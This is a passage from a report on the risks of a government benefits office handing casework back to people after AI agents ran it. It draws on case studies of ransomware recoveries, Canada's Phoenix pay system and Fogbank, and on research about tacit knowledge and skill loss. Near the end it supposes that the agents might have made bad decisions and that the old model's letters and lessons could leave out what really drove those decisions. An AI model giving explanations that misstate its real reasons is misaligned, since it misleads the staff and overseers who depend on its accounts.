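Finished files also have to reach the people taking over in time. In 2020 Joe Biden's team couldn't formally begin work inside the agencies until 23 November, when the head of the General Services Administration recognised him as the apparent winner. In 2024 Donald Trump's team didn't sign the agreement that gave it access to agencies until 26 November. Agencies had to finish their transition materials by 1 November in both years, so the materials were of little use to the new team for more than three weeks. These delays had political causes, but a benefits office could lose weeks in a similar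 way if nobody had decided who may open the files.

### Ireland's health service in 2021

On 14 May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service. The HSE switched off all its systems to stop the damage from spreading. Staff lost access to the patient information, laboratory and scanning systems, and went back to pen and paper.

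Many Irish hospitals still had paper charts, which probably helped. Dublin's Rotunda maternity hospital relied on electronic records and cancelled most outpatient visits, except those for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. Its doctors and midwives were as skilled as before but lacked each patient's history, much as a new caseworker would not know the state of an open claim.

Recovery took about four months. By 21 September the HSE had decrypted all its servers and restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The attackers had handed over a decryption key after six days, without being paid. PwC, which carried out the official review, concluded that recovery would very likely have taken considerably longer without the key. The review also found that the HSE had not prepared for such a widespread loss of IT. Staff had to spend time during the crisis working out which applications they had and which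 to restore first. A current inventory, like the one in FEMA's essential records packet, would have saved some of that time.

### Hackney Council from 2020

In October 2020 a ransomware attack hit Hackney Council in London, which handles housing benefit, council tax and social care. The council's newer cloud services, including email and shared documents, kept working, but staff lost many of the older systems that held their cases. They had to work manually, and delays built up.

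Some services didn't return to normal until 2022. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the council in July 2024. It found that the attackers had encrypted about 440,000 files, affecting at least 280,000 people, and deleted 10% of the council's backups. It criticised the council for failing to install a security update and leaving an insecure password on an unused account. The council disputed some of these findings.

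Hackney does similar work to the benefits office, and its recovery took far longer than the 30 days US agencies must plan for. The regulator's reprimand is good evidence of how long the disruption lasted, but because the regulator was investigating data security, it is weak evidence of how well staff decided claims by hand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits recovery

In the Netherlands, officials had to reconsider old cases that their own administration had decided wrongly. For years the tax administration had treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their entire childcare benefit, often over small errors such as a missing signature. It used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications to check. The parliamentary inquiry's report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") led the government to resign in January 2021.

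A new recovery organisation had to work out what had happened to each parent in each year and what the state owed them. The information was spread over several systems, and the files were often incomplete. Parents who asked for their files waited a long time, and some received pages with most of the text blacked out. The inquiry found that the tax administration had not managed its information properly.

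The government dealt with this partly by requiring less proof. A parent who passed a quick first check received €30,000 before officials had reconstructed the whole case. Where documents were missing, officials generally gave the parent the benefit of the doubt. This was fair to people the state had wronged, but it meant the state paid for the gaps in its records. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and the government recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The work began in 2020 and was still unfinished in 2025.

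Of the three cases, the Dutch one most closely resembles a hand-back, because many of the officials had to understand decisions that other people had made years earlier. Their task was harder in some ways, since they couldn't follow the earlier practice, which had produced unlawful or unreasonably harsh decisions, and many parents no longer trusted them. A benefits office whose agents had decided most claims properly could leave the closed ones alone. But if it discovered a fault affecting years of claims, such as an unlawful rule on bonuses, it would face much the same task.

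### Federal staff losses and rehiring since 2025

US agencies have lost many experienced people since 2025, including more than 25,000 at the IRS. These losses don't show how much knowledge was lost, since some who left may have trained a successor or written a good manual. There is more direct evidence from the Small Business Administration, which could not explain its missing AI inventories to GAO. The matter was only a few years old, but the remaining staff couldn't explain it and the files didn't contain the answer.

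In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, dismissed some of its staff and within days tried to reverse most of the dismissals. NBC News reported that the agency had trouble reaching them because they had lost access to their government email accounts. FEMA's rosters have the same weakness because the contact details they must include are the office, work email address and government phone number. A benefits office that hopes to recall its former caseworkers should keep their private contact details, with their consent.

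In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the General Services Administration was inviting hundreds of employees it had let go to return after about seven months. They had done the work before, so they probably needed little more than an update on what had changed. Rehiring is therefore a good option in the first months after a function moves to AI agents. After several years, many former staff will have retired or found other jobs, and the rules they remember will be out of date.

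### When the gap lasts for years

Continuity plans are designed for short interruptions. Part 1223's example of an emergency is an interruption of a week or less, and FEMA's minimum is 30 days. FEMA says agencies should choose emergency staff partly for their "knowledge and expertise in performing these essential functions". In Ireland and Hackney, the people who switched to pen and paper had been doing the same job the day before. They knew what a normal case looked like, which colleague to call and which step they could safely skip.

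Few of the benefits office's staff have that experience, and those who do may have lost some skill after three years. Staff in Ireland and Hackney were also waiting for their systems to come back, so they could postpone some work and improvise the rest. After a hand-back, the office has no old system to wait for, so an improvised procedure may become permanent.

The difference in experience has a large effect on the backlog. Suppose the office receives 400 new claims each working day, and an experienced caseworker decides ten a day. Forty experienced caseworkers would only keep up with new claims, while fifty would also clear the 6,000 open claims in 60 working days. But if the fifty are newcomers who decide five claims a day, the office falls behind by 150 claims a day. After six weeks it would have 10,500 open claims, even with perfect files.

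The office could reduce this risk by giving the people on its roster 200 new claims every year to decide without the agents. An ordinary continuity exercise might just move the supervisors to another building and confirm that the agents still run there. From the claims exercise, the office would learn how fast its staff work and which instructions they can't follow, and at least a few people would have decided claims recently. The exercise would take 20 working days of staff time a year at ten claims a day, or 40 at five.

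## Research on whether written records can pass on know-how

Newcomers with perfect files could still fall behind because they decide claims more slowly than experienced caseworkers. Better instructions would close that gap only if experienced staff can put what they know into words, and scholars have disagreed since the 1940s about how fully people can do this.

### What people can't write down and what they haven't

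The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argued that know-how can't consist only of knowing rules. A caseworker who has the rule "count regular income" must still apply it sensibly to each claim. If that took a second rule, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. Ryle's argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the ability to apply the rules is specific to the office. Anyone who can read a payslip and follow an employer's letter already has much of it.

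Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea of tacit knowledge. Polanyi summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was a cyclist, who stays upright by steering according to her lean and speed, which a physicist can express as a formula, though nobody learns to ride from it.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The distinction matters to an agency because writing more can capture only the knowledge that can be formulated. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, separated the two in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He calls knowledge relational if somebody could write it down but hasn't, perhaps to keep it secret or because they don't realise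 that others lack it. Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and Taber (2013) explains in a review of the book that individuals draw on it through their connections with other people.

The invented benefits office needs very little somatic knowledge. If experienced staff there never counted a first Christmas bonus, their practice would be relational knowledge, because one sentence could record it. Knowing which excuses are "good cause" for a late claim is closer to collective knowledge, because it depends partly on what people currently consider reasonable.

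### Laser builders and compiler writers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970. Someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. Collins interviewed members of each laboratory and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. He could easily tell who had learned it by whether their laser worked.

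Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on people from it. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that nobody succeeded with help from a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself.

Some of the missing knowledge was simple. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be very precise. A second laboratory found them impossible to machine, but a third had filed the shape roughly from templates and a fourth had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer, an electrical property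 that people at the time thought insignificant and so would not have put in a manual.

Collins's study is weaker evidence about good documentation than its fame suggests. Scientists admitted to him that their articles deliberately left out details a rival would need to copy the laser. By 1974 one unusually complete article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it. The laboratory began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances, and Collins didn't yet know whether the attempt would work. He also accepted that he couldn't rule out someone building the laser from publications alone.

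Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a case in which the documents were good and nobody withheld anything. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language, and had the full program text, detailed documentation and advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that ignored features the documentation discussed at length and would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

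Naur concluded that programmers hold a "theory" of their program that no document fully contains. *Programming as Theory Building: A Summary* traces this use of the word to Ryle, who held that someone with a theory can do a task and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In the benefits office, a newcomer might write a special rule for gift vouchers without noticing that the rule on irregular payments already covers them. Her rule might give the right result at first but later conflict with another rule.

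Naur's account comes from his own experience, and group A was judging changes to its own work. No comparison group worked without the documents. So the case shows that good documents weren't enough for skilled readers, but not how much they helped group B.

### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons design stopped and designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because later designers would have to reinvent part of the work rather than copy it. They base this argument on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they report that the designers they interviewed didn't think computer programs had replaced judgement. Designers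 have an interest in saying this, since it makes them seem hard to replace.

An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s provides contrary evidence. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Experts considered their design workable. But the physicists didn't have to build it, and when they needed a test result, experienced weapons scientists worked it out for them. The experiment is good evidence that newcomers can learn principles from documents, but only weak evidence that they can learn to make the product.

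In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to resume making Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, after a gap of about a decade. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The first refurbished warhead was a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop an alternative material and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

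NNSA disputed part of this. It denied forgetting the recipe but conceded that retirements had complicated the work, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* records that a Los Alamos journal published an article that year titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the Los Alamos article's account of how staff rebuilt the process from historical records. Their new Fogbank was purer than the old, but it didn't work as required because an impurity in the old material had been essential. The original makers apparently hadn't recorded this, perhaps because they didn't know it. If they didn't, even a perfect handover from them would have failed.

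Lost know-how was only part of the problem. The new factory opened about a year late, which GAO says almost exactly matches the delay in the programme, and NNSA used its pilot plant less than planned. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore thinks poor planning mattered at least as much as the missing staff. NNSA also put off work on an alternative material because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier programme had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

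*Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989, left hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that these records help its staff make better-informed decisions about the same work today. This is the laboratory's own assessment, and the staff who use the records are experts, but it suggests that detailed production records remain useful to trained people decades later.

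### When written instructions do work

Controlled experiments show that instructions can improve performance considerably, at least for the situations they cover. In a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-theatre teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest during surgery. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had a checklist and 23% when they worked from memory. They were already trained, so the checklist reminded them what to do and didn't have to teach them how to do it.

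Issuing a checklist may not be enough to reproduce the benefit seen in a pilot. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients in eight hospitals that piloted a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues found a much smaller fall, from 0.71% to 0.65%, when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, and this fall could have been due to chance. Neither study had a randomised comparison group. Staff in Ontario may have completed the checklists without changing how they worked, or the pilot hospitals may have had more room to improve.

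Worked examples, which are problems with every step of the solution written out, are more relevant for beginners. Sweller and Cooper found in 1985 that students who studied worked algebra problems later solved similar ones faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised by solving problems themselves. The advantage mostly disappeared on problems with a different structure. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Barbieri and colleagues estimated the average benefit in mathematics at 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

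The benefits office could turn 100 closed claims into worked examples fairly cheaply, and these examples would probably teach newcomers to calculate income. To help with unfamiliar claims, the examples should include pairs of claims that look alike but have different results, and explain why the results differ.

### How caseworkers learn and apply rules

Close observation of office work suggests that staff learn much of it from one another. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau described agents in a US federal agency who checked whether firms complied with the law. Officially, agents had to ask their supervisor about difficult cases, but they often asked a colleague instead because frequent questions to the supervisor could make them look incompetent. A file of the supervisor's answers would have missed many of the conversations in which agents worked out what to do.

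Etienne Wenger observed medical claims processors at a large US insurer for *Communities of Practice* (1998). For claims that involved a second insurer, the processors had a worksheet that took them through the calculation line by line. They could complete it, but it didn't explain why the calculation worked, and they had trouble answering customers who phoned to ask about a surprising result.

Both accounts are old and each covers only a few offices, so they can't show how common these patterns are. Wenger's account is still the closest match to a benefits office. New staff with a worksheet for bonuses could probably pay most claims correctly from the start, but they would struggle with appeals and any claim the worksheet didn't cover.

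### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government cut experienced administrative staff before it knew whether new software could do their work. Each department used to have its own pay advisers, who entered changes such as parental leave, advised employees and corrected errors. By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 of these positions in 46 departments and agencies (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Phoenix Pay Problems*, 2017). It replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. In February 2016 it began to introduce Phoenix, a pay system it expected to automate enough tasks for the 460 advisers to do the work of 1,200. The reorganisation had a budget of C$310 million, and the government hoped to save about C$70 million a year (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018).

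The figures below cover the departments that the centre served.

| Date | Outstanding pay requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015, hiring at the centre complete | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016, just before Phoenix | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| April 2016, second group of departments joins | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

By then, about 49,000 employees had waited over a year for a request to be processed. About 51% of employees across the government had an error in their pay of 19 April 2017. On 30 June, uncorrected overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million.

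Requests more than doubled during 2015, when the new advisers were still using the 40-year-old system. A loss of know-how could explain the increase, but so could the centre's growing workload, as departments were still transferring files to Miramichi. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, an official attributed the failure partly to the cutting of 700 compensation positions and the resulting loss of "critical capacity and expertise".

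Phoenix was also faulty. According to a report published by the House of Commons of Canada, it couldn't process requests for retroactive pay at launch, and executives ignored obvious signs that neither the software nor the centre was ready. Another 55 departments and agencies used Phoenix but kept their roughly 800 advisers, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that errors rose across all departments. Keeping the advisers therefore didn't prevent the errors, though it may have helped departments correct them. The best test of that would have been the number of outstanding requests in those 55 bodies, but the auditors couldn't get the figures.

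The case is also a warning about relying on written rules. Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. The agreements were in writing throughout, so a lack of formal rules doesn't explain what went wrong.

Nearly ten years after the launch, the centre still had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, about 7% of them more than six years old, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* (2026). The government is replacing Phoenix at a preliminary estimate of more than C$4.2 billion, equal to 60 years of the savings it had expected. That money buys a new personnel and pay system for the whole government, so it doesn't measure the cost of the lost know-how. But an agency thinking of dismissing its last caseworkers should compare the savings with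 the possible cost of rebuilding the work.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists estimate organisational forgetting from production records. A factory usually needs fewer hours per unit as its total output grows. If it needs more hours again after a slow period, some of its experience has apparently lost its value. Argote, Beckman and Epple used this formula in a 1990 study of American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War:

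```
K(next month) = λ × K(this month) + q
```

K is the stock of experience, measured in units of past output. The factor λ (lambda) is the share that survives each month, and q is the month's new output. If production stops, q is zero and the stock after n months is its original size multiplied by λ to the power of n.

| Industry and study | Share kept each month | After one year | After three years |
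|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues (1990) | 75% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson (2007) | About 95% | 54% | 16% |
| Lockheed's TriStar airliner, Benkard (2000) | About 96% | 61% | 23% |

The one-year and three-year results assume that production stopped completely, which it didn't in these studies. Thompson's much lower estimate of forgetting came from better data on the same type of ship. Darr, Argote and Epple studied a service business, 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania, and estimated in 1995 that only 83% of experience survived each week, or about half after a month.

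Suppose the benefits office decided 8,000 claims a month by hand for many years before it introduced agents. If it kept 96% of its experience from each month to the next, the TriStar rate, its stock of experience would have levelled off at 200,000 claims, the point at which it loses 8,000 a month and gains 8,000. After three years of deciding no claims by hand, it would have about 46,000 left. If a caseworker needs 20% less time with each doubling of experience, an illustrative figure, each claim would then take about 60% longer. Fifty caseworkers who once decided ten claims a day each would decide about 310 a day in total, 90 fewer than the 400 that arrive.

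If the office had kept deciding 400 claims a month by hand, or one in twenty, its stock of experience would be about 54,000 and each claim would still take roughly 50% longer. By this calculation, deciding that sample by hand hardly helps, but the formula treats experience as one pool shared by the whole office. The few people who decided those claims would have kept most of their own skill and could teach the rest.

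At the rate of 75% a month, each claim would take about 28 times as long after three years, which is implausible for people who can still read the regulations, so the fastest estimates shouldn't be extended over such a long gap. The formula also can't separate what people forgot from what left with departing staff or disappeared from the files, so no study in the table shows how much good records would slow the loss.

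### Skill loss among people who use AI

Staff may lose skill even if they stay in the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. About three months after its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study of 1,443 patients was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

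People who use AI while learning a task may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the task. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. A supervisor who had spent three years approving the agents' refusals might resemble the programmers who had the AI write their code.

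Working with AI can also build people's skills. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied over 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggested replies from an AI system. The workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and newcomers gained the most. When the system went down, workers who had used it were still faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from it. Customer support resembles casework more than colonoscopy does. However, these workers wrote to every customer themselves and could see whether a suggestion solved the problem.

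All three studies followed people who still did the task. In the benefits office, most staff have never decided a claim or have not decided one in three years, so these results are an uncertain guide to how much they would remember.

### From laboratories to benefit claims

Casework is easier to write down than laser building because it consists mostly of reading, calculation and writing, and requires no delicate adjustment of equipment. Caseworkers also have no rivals to keep secrets from, and the law already requires some explanation of refusals. So more of their tacit knowledge is probably relational, the kind an agency can record if someone asks the right questions.

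But a caseworker gets much worse feedback than a laser builder, who can see at once that a laser doesn't work and can phone for help. If a caseworker wrongly ignores a bonus, the payment looks like any other, and a claimant who was wrongly refused may not appeal. The office could use bad instructions for years without finding out. Experienced colleagues normally catch some of these errors, but after a hand-back the office may have hardly any experienced staff.

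Fogbank is the better comparison for practices that came from the model's weights. Collins's laser builders could usually visit someone who had the missing knowledge, even if that person didn't know it was important. There may be nobody who knows how the agents treated "thank-you payments", in which case the office would have to work it out from records or experiments, as Los Alamos had to discover the role of the impurity.

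The nuclear cases also involved products that had to match the old ones closely. Weapons makers could not freely change a material whose old version had passed nuclear tests. A benefits office, by contrast, can adopt any lawful rule on bonuses that newcomers understand.

### An AI tutor for returning staff

An AI system that can do the work could perhaps also teach it, by answering a newcomer's questions at any hour, inventing practice claims and explaining mistakes. The evidence that AI can teach is fairly good. In a 2025 experiment with 194 Harvard physics students, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. The tutor covered standard physics, and the teachers had written the correct solutions in advance.

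How much people learn from an AI tutor depends heavily on its design. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran mathematics practice sessions with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave teacher-written hints without revealing the answer largely removed this harm. New caseworkers under pressure from 6,000 open claims would have good reason to ask the tutor for the answer.

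An AI tutor also has to be available after the hand-back. If the agents were stopped only because they were too expensive, the office could still use the same model as a tutor, since teaching fifty people takes far fewer model calls than deciding every claim. If the vendor withdrew the model or the government banned it, the office would need another one. The replacement could teach the regulations and anything in the office's files, but it would be a middle man in Collins's sense, because it had never done the office's work and couldn't teach the practices that existed only in the old model's weights.

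Staff also cannot rely on the old model's lessons if the office stopped the agents because of bad decisions. Those lessons, like the model's letters, could leave out what really influenced the decisions, and newcomers are the least able to notice such omissions.

The office can avoid most of these problems by using the AI to prepare lessons while the agents are still running. It could have the model draft 200 practice claims, each with a solution and a note on the mistakes newcomers are likely to make. Experienced caseworkers would check and correct the drafts, which the office would keep as ordinary text. At 15 minutes per claim, this would take 50 hours. The checking has to happen before the last experienced caseworkers leave, because a newcomer can't tell whether a solution is wrong.
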